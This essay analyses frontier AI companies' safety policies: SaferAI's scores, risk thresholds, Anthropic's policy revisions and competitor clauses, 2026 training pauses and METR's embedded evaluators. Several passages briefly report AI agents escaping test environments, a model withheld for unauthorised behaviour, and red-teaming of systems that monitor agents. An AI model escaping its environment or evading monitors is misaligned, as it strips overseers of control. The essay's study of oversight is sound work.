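The defence that the science isn't ready seems to explain only some of the low scores. It fits the results for analysing risk, where even the best available provisions reach only 39 percent. It doesn't explain the results for governance, because companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without a scientific breakthrough. The best governance provisions reach 75 percent, but the median policy reaches only 20. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve policies scored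 zero on internal audit.

A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that higher scores appear feasible. Some of the better provisions are easy to copy. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. But 54 percent is probably a little optimistic, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also picks out the cases where the graders were most generous, and no company has shown that it can carry out all these provisions together.

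The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct. xAI promised to share the results of its evaluations but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for such results. Another company might take precautions that it never describes. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind, which used more discretionary phrases. But AI Lab Watch, a website that also rated companies on other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The focus on written policies helps explain the difference. Companies also get credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality, so one could score well with a clear threshold set far too high.

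SaferAI wasn't a neutral grader. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, led the work that proposed its benchmark, so a low score partly means that a company hasn't adopted SaferAI's own idea of good risk management. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Readers can check the published reasoning for favouritism, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark is right. Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic came first with version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, and the current version could score differently.

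### What a numerical limit would change

The case for this benchmark dates from 2023, when the first responsible scaling policies appeared. Critics familiar with safety standards in other industries argued that the companies had not decided how much risk is acceptable, a basic step in risk management. Even under ISO 31000, a general international standard that many specialists consider weak, an organisation should define how much risk it may take and how it will measure likelihood.

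The critics argued that a capability threshold describes a possible cause of harm but not how likely the harm is. A company might decide that a model is too dangerous if it would enable most people with a life-sciences degree to make a biological weapon. To say whether a model that enabled only a tenth of them would be acceptable, the company would first have to decide what chance of an attack is tolerable. The critics also complained that the policies had no systematic search for unexpected dangers, an objection that Collman and colleagues later repeated. The engineers at Chernobyl, for example, hadn't thought that the accident was possible.

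In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon, and in tests its safeguards stop 98 percent of attempts to get that help. A panel could reasonably say yes or no to whether this "sufficiently minimizes" the risk, because the phrase doesn't set a numerical threshold.

Now suppose the policy also limits the added risk of an attack that kills thousands to 1 in 1,000 a year. The company estimates that 20 people a year will seriously try to use the model for such an attack, that the safeguards will fail to stop 2 percent of them, and that 1 percent of those who get help will succeed where they would otherwise have failed. The added risk each year is about

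$$20 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.004,$$

or 1 in 250. That is four times the limit, so the company can't release the model yet. It also knows how much better its safeguards have to be. If they failed against only 0.5 percent of attackers, the risk would fall to 1 in 1,000.

The company can measure only one of these three inputs. It can pay testers to attack the safeguards, though real attackers may be more persistent. It has no reliable count of people planning such attacks, since most of them keep quiet, and it can't run an experiment to see how many would succeed. If the number of attackers could be four times higher or lower than the estimate, and their chance of success five times higher or lower, the risk could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 12. The limit falls inside that range, so a company eager to release its model could choose inputs that put the estimated risk below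 the limit.

This is a serious objection to letting the number decide by itself. But the calculation would still improve the argument, because a critic could ask where the figure of 20 attackers came from, whereas there is little to check in the word "sufficiently". The policy could require the company to use the cautious end of the range. To keep the company from choosing its own inputs, the 2023 critics also suggested that an independent body select a panel of forecasters and risk experts, who would make their estimates using a published method.

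Nuclear engineers also began with very few accidents to learn from and argued for years over how to estimate the chance of one. US regulators now expect a reactor design to have a theoretical chance of core damage of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. But those engineers understood how a reactor works and could study its pumps and valves separately. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, so comparable figures for AI would deserve much less trust.

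OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework doesn't include these estimates or the highest probability of harm that OpenAI would accept. Publishing even rough figures would let outsiders see whether the company was becoming more tolerant of risk as its models improved.

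### The LeCun test

Another way to judge a policy is the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has often dismissed worries about advanced AI. In the test, another company adopts a copy of the policy as binding and gives the job of carrying it out to someone who thinks such worries are mostly nonsense. The policy passes if the company would still behave safely, or if its failures would at least be obvious enough for others to hold it to account.

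The Preparedness Framework would probably fail the first part. A sceptical chief executive could insist that "meaningful" assistance meant a very large increase, set lenient pass marks for the automated tests, and conclude that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk they didn't believe in. They could also decide that no release warranted outside testing. None of this would clearly break the rules. The security requirements would be harder to evade, because a company can't easily fake measures such as multi-factor authentication. The duty to halt would apply only if the chief executive accepted that a model was at the Critical level.

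The framework might do better on the second part. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the results for major releases, so outside experts could notice if the tests became too easy. This would make careless testing harder to hide, although the experts' criticism wouldn't stop a release and the sceptic could withhold details to protect security or trade secrets.

Critics who apply the test concede that nobody knows how to write a policy that passes it without being extremely conservative. A rule strict enough to bind a sceptic would also bind a careful manager, even when the manager could see that it served no purpose. Anthropic found that even a three-month deadline for tests encouraged rushed work. Some of the vagueness is therefore needed to let competent people use their judgment.

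Vague policies can also achieve a lot when the people in charge take them seriously. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff regularly build tests and review the results, and employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation and report suspected violations. Staff who do this for release after release learn where the tests go wrong, so the company doesn't have to find out in a hurry when a dangerous model arrives. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current policies may be better suited to improving a company's internal practices than to making it accountable to outsiders.

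However, such habits last only as long as managers support them. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI chose to "deprioritize safety drills" and focus on continuous red-teaming. That change may have been a sensible use of people's time, and a rigid policy would have prevented it. But a drill might have exposed the confusion over automatic shutdown before staff had to deal with it during the September 2026 escape.

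## How commitments change when keeping them is costly

Vague wording makes a policy easy to follow. When a clear promise becomes hard to keep, a company that doesn't want to break it openly can either rewrite the policy or use a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards or avoid a delay because of what rival developers do. Anthropic did some of each in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to stop with narrower duties that depend on what its rivals do.

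### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

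The basic promise survived that revision. Anthropic described the October 2024 version as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The later changes vary in direction:

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, with a halt if safeguards lag | Starting point |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Ability to survive and copy itself independently now prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards; new threshold for AI research; wider competitor exception | Mixed |
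| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two | Somewhat stricter |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | General duty to stop removed; Roadmaps and Risk Reports added | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change |
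| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust gains powers over outside review | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold revised again | Unclear |

Not every revision weakens a commitment, but the clearest loosening came when a requirement was about to become expensive. Version 2.2 loosened the security standard at such a point, and the company released version 3.0 when its leaders thought its models might reach much more demanding thresholds within two years.

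### When Anthropic must now delay

An appendix to version 3.0 specifies when Anthropic will hold back. The duties to delay concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. As a working test, Anthropic asked whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. There are three commitments:

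- **Anthropic in the lead.** If it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Careful competitors.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay as needed until its own precautions reduce risk at least as much as theirs.
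- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. It won't necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic has a two-month lead and needs five months to make a model safe enough. It would have waited all five months under the original policy, but under the appendix it could go ahead after about two months, once its lead was gone, with three months of safety work unfinished.

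In some situations Anthropic has no duty to delay. If Anthropic, a careful rival and a careless rival are all close to building a highly capable model, Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and can't show that every competitor is safe. It could then continue even without a strong argument that its own model is safe. This case is realistic because the leading companies are closely matched and can't see much of one another's precautions.

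The burden of proof has also shifted. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous. Under the appendix, by contrast, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it lacks clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

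### Public targets and Risk Reports

Anthropic has replaced the duty to stop with published targets for its safety work and regular reports on the risk it is taking. The targets, listed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, have included keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work, and building an internal red team that finds more ways past the safeguards than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments". It promises to grade itself openly and to try not to lower a goal just because it failed to reach it.

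In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goals of launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Meeting these goals doesn't show that any risk fell, because they only required Anthropic to start projects and write a report. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out.

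Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that estimates the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must disclose when its models pose a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with rivals, and it judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must describe how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation.

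METR had suggested something similar in a 2023 essay on responsible scaling policies. It said a developer could continue scaling if others' scaling was unacceptably dangerous, but should first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic kept much of the disclosure but not the requirement to exhaust the alternatives, and can now acknowledge a serious risk in a published report and continue scaling.

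### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic's official reason for the rewrite is that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

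Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended the rewrite with a different emphasis, speaking for himself. He had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy had design flaws. He doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with success in making models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal they thought they could reach. People generally understood the policy's next levels to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within two years except by pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long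 shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. He also felt that the policy was putting pressure on the company's risk assessments, which is a plausible side effect of any rule under which an unwelcome finding can stop the business.

Karnofsky also argues that rigid promises can misdirect effort. To meet its security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its network, which slow the theft of a large model. He thinks these were a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements to its general security.

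Karnofsky's main argument against a company pausing alone is that it may be in what he calls a grey zone, where it can't show that a risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4, it still lacked compelling evidence either way, despite paying for a large randomised trial. He thinks a company that paused on such evidence would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

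Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. Some took jobs at Anthropic believing that it would stop if safety fell behind, and some outsiders trusted it more than its rivals for the same reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) indirectly supports this complaint. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He doesn't specifically mention the promise to pause, but a company that recruits on its reputation for restraint benefits from such a promise before having to keep it.

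Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to its policy, though he notes that the company always reserved the right to revise it. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he thought that people would treat every later loosening as dishonourable. Critics could accept a less ambitious version, because employees and governments could have predicted Anthropic's conduct better from a modest promise that it kept than from an ambitious one that it withdrew before the hardest part applied.

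His case against fixed lists of safeguards is strong, because nobody in 2023 could have known which security measures would matter most in 2026. But Anthropic could have rewritten the lists and kept the duty to stop, so his argument for removing that duty also needs the claim that a long pause by one company would do more harm than good.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with a High or Critical level of that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than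 the other developer's. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix when the company is unsure what its rivals have done. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after confirming what a rival has done, while Anthropic doesn't have to delay until it has established certain facts about its rivals.

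The reasoning behind the clause is that an attacker who can get help from a careless company gains little from a second source. This is true for each company individually. If five companies offered equally dangerous models, any of them could argue that withdrawing its own would change little, because the attacker could use the other four. But if all five withdrew their models, the attacker would have none of them to use.

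OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer sets a low standard, because the comparison is with the company whose carelessness triggered the clause. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of attacks and a rival's stopped 40 percent, OpenAI could drop to 50 percent and still keep its promise. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has stayed within that limit.

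### Two developers deciding whether to pause

A simple game shows why companies attach these conditions. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or continue. The numbers show how much each developer values the result, counting both profit and safety, with A's number first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. So A does better by continuing, whether or not B pauses, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

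Now suppose a developer that continues alone gets only 2.5, perhaps because a law fines it, customers and employees leave, or it comes to fear its own model. If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. A joint pause is therefore stable, because neither developer gains by leaving it. But if B continues, A still does better by continuing, so both may also keep continuing and get 2 each.

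A's choice then depends on what it expects B to do. If $p$ is the probability that B pauses, A should pause when

$$3p + 1(1-p) > 2.5p + 2(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is greater than two-thirds. A developer that can't see its rival's training runs may never be that confident. Conditional promises don't solve this problem by themselves. If each company promises to pause once it has strong evidence that the other has done so, both may keep waiting for the evidence. Fudan University describes a proposal that tries to avoid this with a synchronised pause by leading laboratories in several countries, which would take effect only with effective verification.

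Even with the original numbers, seeing what the other developer does can help if the two face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose A breaks a joint pause and B responds by never pausing again. A gets 4 instead of 3 in the first round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Breaking the pause makes sense only if A cares little about the future or expects an early lead to settle the contest.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi discusses the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. According to him, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also read the filing to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone, except by admitting outside evaluators.

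### What companies held back in 2026

Companies nevertheless gave up time or sales for safety in 2026, and some did so alone:

| When | Company | What it held back | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Wider release of Mythos | The release date |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Only its announcement |
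| By mid-September | Meta | A Muse model, over safety and security concerns | Only its announcement |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Only its announcement |
| Late September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | That it didn't release the model |
| Late September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, which it first offered with restricted access | Who could use it |
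| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of some new models | The missing releases, but not the training dates |

OpenAI paused training more than once after its agents escaped from their test environments. The company has since said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI hasn't quantified this.

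Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive than a short training pause, because OpenAI had already paid to build the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Outsiders can also check this decision more easily than most, since customers know whether they can buy a model.

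Anthropic's longest known delay was with Mythos. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter essay, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back for four months.

Few of these decisions seem to have come from a clause that required a company to stop. Anthropic apparently never halted training under the promise it made in 2023, but it delayed training within a year of removing that promise. This suggests that incidents, public pressure and managers' own worries influenced the companies more than their written policies did. The old promise may still have been useful, since the models of 2026 were more dangerous than earlier ones and the promise might have required a longer delay than Anthropic chose.

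### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The reasoning is much the same as in the 2023 policy, but Anthropic now applied it by choice. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

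Anthropic will use some of the extra time to protect the model's weights. It is replacing outside software, which could give attackers a way in, with its own, and plans to move more research into its restricted computing clusters. Mathur also reports that the company is improving the data and tasks it trains models on, and that before adopting new training methods, it is checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

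METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the AP report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). At that pace, six weeks of progress is equivalent to about twelve weeks of the previous year's, so a six-week delay is bigger than it would once have been. But the delay affects only one stage of one model. Anthropic could keep improving its existing models in the meantime, and it had released new versions of two of them on 9 November.

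Anthropic also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the waiting period may be extended.

The time lost to this rule depends on how much better the new model is. If researchers work 10 percent faster with the new model, two weeks' work with the old one would take them $14/1.1 \approx 12.7$ days, so the rule delays them by about 1.3 days. If the new model doubles their speed, the delay is 7 days. The rule therefore has little effect now unless models are improving in large jumps, but it would matter more if the loop sped up.

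*Same Song, New Ticker* raises several doubts. Outsiders can't check the original start date or the new one. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule, and it hasn't announced that anyone will check which jobs use the new model.

The delay that Amodei announced in November may not have been news either. Anthropic had already disclosed in its October stock market filing that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the two delays as the same one. That is probably right, although the filing attributed the delay to the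 risk of theft and Amodei also mentioned alignment.

If so, the filing makes the delay more credible, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. It also makes the November announcement look less like a new sacrifice, because Anthropic had already described the same decision as a business risk before selling shares. After the sale, it presented the decision as an example of responsibility.

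Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors did not see a costly sacrifice, but a single day's price is weak evidence. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes. Investors who had read the October filing may also have already known about the delay. Even if the announcement caused some of the rise, investors may have expected safer models to sell better, or new regulation to hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

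### Proposals for a slower industry

Amodei wants the law to apply similar limits to every frontier developer. In September he asked the industry to slow down, and in November he proposed legislation based on risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside each company, limits on AI improving itself, and control of the overall pace. Regulators could block a developer from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to follow a similar rule on its own. A law would remove its main reason for giving up that promise, at least with respect to other developers the law covered.

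Amodei still rejects a complete stop because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The critic thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would discover that he was wrong. The critic also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, which would show whether competition is his main objection.

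The proposed rules could help or hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford such waits and tests more easily than a newcomer approaching the frontier. The law would exempt developers well behind the frontier, which limits this objection. A long wait would most hurt the company that gains most from using its own models in research, possibly Anthropic.

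A better reason for suspicion is a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, and would have let the federal government seek a halt only when a model posed an imminent risk of very serious harm. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise the part about state rules, and in November Amodei wrote that federal law should primarily be a minimum that states can exceed. The final text of any bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence of its position than the leaked draft or what Amodei wrote.

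OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment. The proposal sets no numerical limit or date and names no one to enforce it. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

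OpenAI also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It is in the same position as a developer in the two-player game that can't see what the other is doing. To partly address this, OpenAI plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. OpenAI thinks perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for capability thresholds.

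Publishing the figure puts OpenAI at some commercial disadvantage, because rivals can see how fast it is advancing. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits words into pieces, so companies would have to agree on a common method before they could compare results. Even then, they could see one another's progress in capability but not whether anyone's safeguards had kept up.

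## Who checks whether commitments are kept

Published perplexity figures can't show whether a company does the safety work it has promised, so somebody has to check that separately. The available checks, from weakest to strongest, differ in what the checker can see and in what happens to a company that breaks its word:

| Check | Who looks | What they can see | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
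| Self-reporting | The company | Everything it records | Whatever the company decides |
| Scorecards | Researchers and nonprofits | Public documents and survey answers | A lower grade and some bad publicity |
| Invited review | Evaluators the company chooses | Internal data, models and staff | A critical report, perhaps with redactions |
| Whistleblowing | Employees | Whatever their jobs show them | An internal inquiry, press coverage or a report to the state |
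| Law | A regulator or attorney general | Required reports and evidence from investigations | Fines |

### Companies' reports on themselves

A company can reveal failures that outsiders would not find. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its responsible scaling policy, for example, it disclosed four departures from the policy's text, including late tests.

But Anthropic also assessed the departures itself, and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases, its remedy included changing or clarifying the policy. Each change may have been sensible, but a rule does little to constrain a company that can change the rule after breaking it.

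Even in a long report, a developer chooses what to disclose. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Scorecards

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is the most direct test of compliance. It scores sixteen companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments of 2023. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did especially badly on protecting unreleased model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

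A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. A company might guard its weights well but not publish the details, since they could help a thief. Another might describe excellent security that its staff often bypass. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should have to disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades how good a company's practices are, whether or not the company promised them. A company that promises little can therefore do well on a test of compliance and badly on the index. The best grade in summer 2026 was Anthropic's C+. But the index, too, mostly scores what companies disclose.

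Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, based on a passage in Anthropic's own system card, the document published with a model. The passage is the right evidence for a transparency index, but it would be poor evidence that Anthropic collects data the way it claims to.

### What invited reviewers have found

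Reviewers who work with a company's permission can see some of the evidence behind its claims. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In its first review, of a pilot report on sabotage by AI models, METR found the evidence reasonably complete and the reasoning mostly clear, and thought Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance.

A later review was much more critical. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic's argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating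 it.

The public couldn't have made all of these criticisms. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the Risk Report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, though it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

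The criticism about acceleration soon became important. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied the pace of research inside Anthropic, using staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers were still using its models mainly as assistants, so a large acceleration had apparently happened well before full automation.

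In a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reached the same conclusion that autumn. This shows what outside review can do, since METR had identified the gap in the argument about six months before it published this estimate. It also shows the limits of outside review, because METR could criticise the February report but couldn't make Anthropic withdraw it or slow down.

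Readers can't check much of METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the downside of the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that an explanation of the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing any secrets.

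METR is unusually independent for an outside reviewer. It depends on donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies for its work, although they give it free access to their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs the companies' permission to review them, and a company can decline to invite a harsh reviewer back. The May review suggests that this hasn't kept METR from criticising Anthropic, though outsiders can't tell whether it withheld other criticisms.

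Other companies have also let METR examine their systems. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved the non-public information that appeared in the public version. METR staff have also spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI attacking the systems that monitor agents, joined at OpenAI by a Redwood Research employee. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Such work can make a company safer if it fixes the problems reviewers find, even if the public never learns the details.

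The companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and the risk will grow as evaluators learn more.

### Evaluators inside the company

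In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. In an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts".

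Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. The arrangement is separate from METR's study of the company's research speed and began near the end of that study.

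The same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's terms are fairly strong, but Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

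Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR appears to meet that standard. It is harder to see how Faculty, another planned evaluator, meets it, because Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. That partnership gives Accenture an obvious reason to go easy on Anthropic.

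Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike the banks, however, Anthropic chose who would examine it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He thinks six people can't audit a frontier laboratory.

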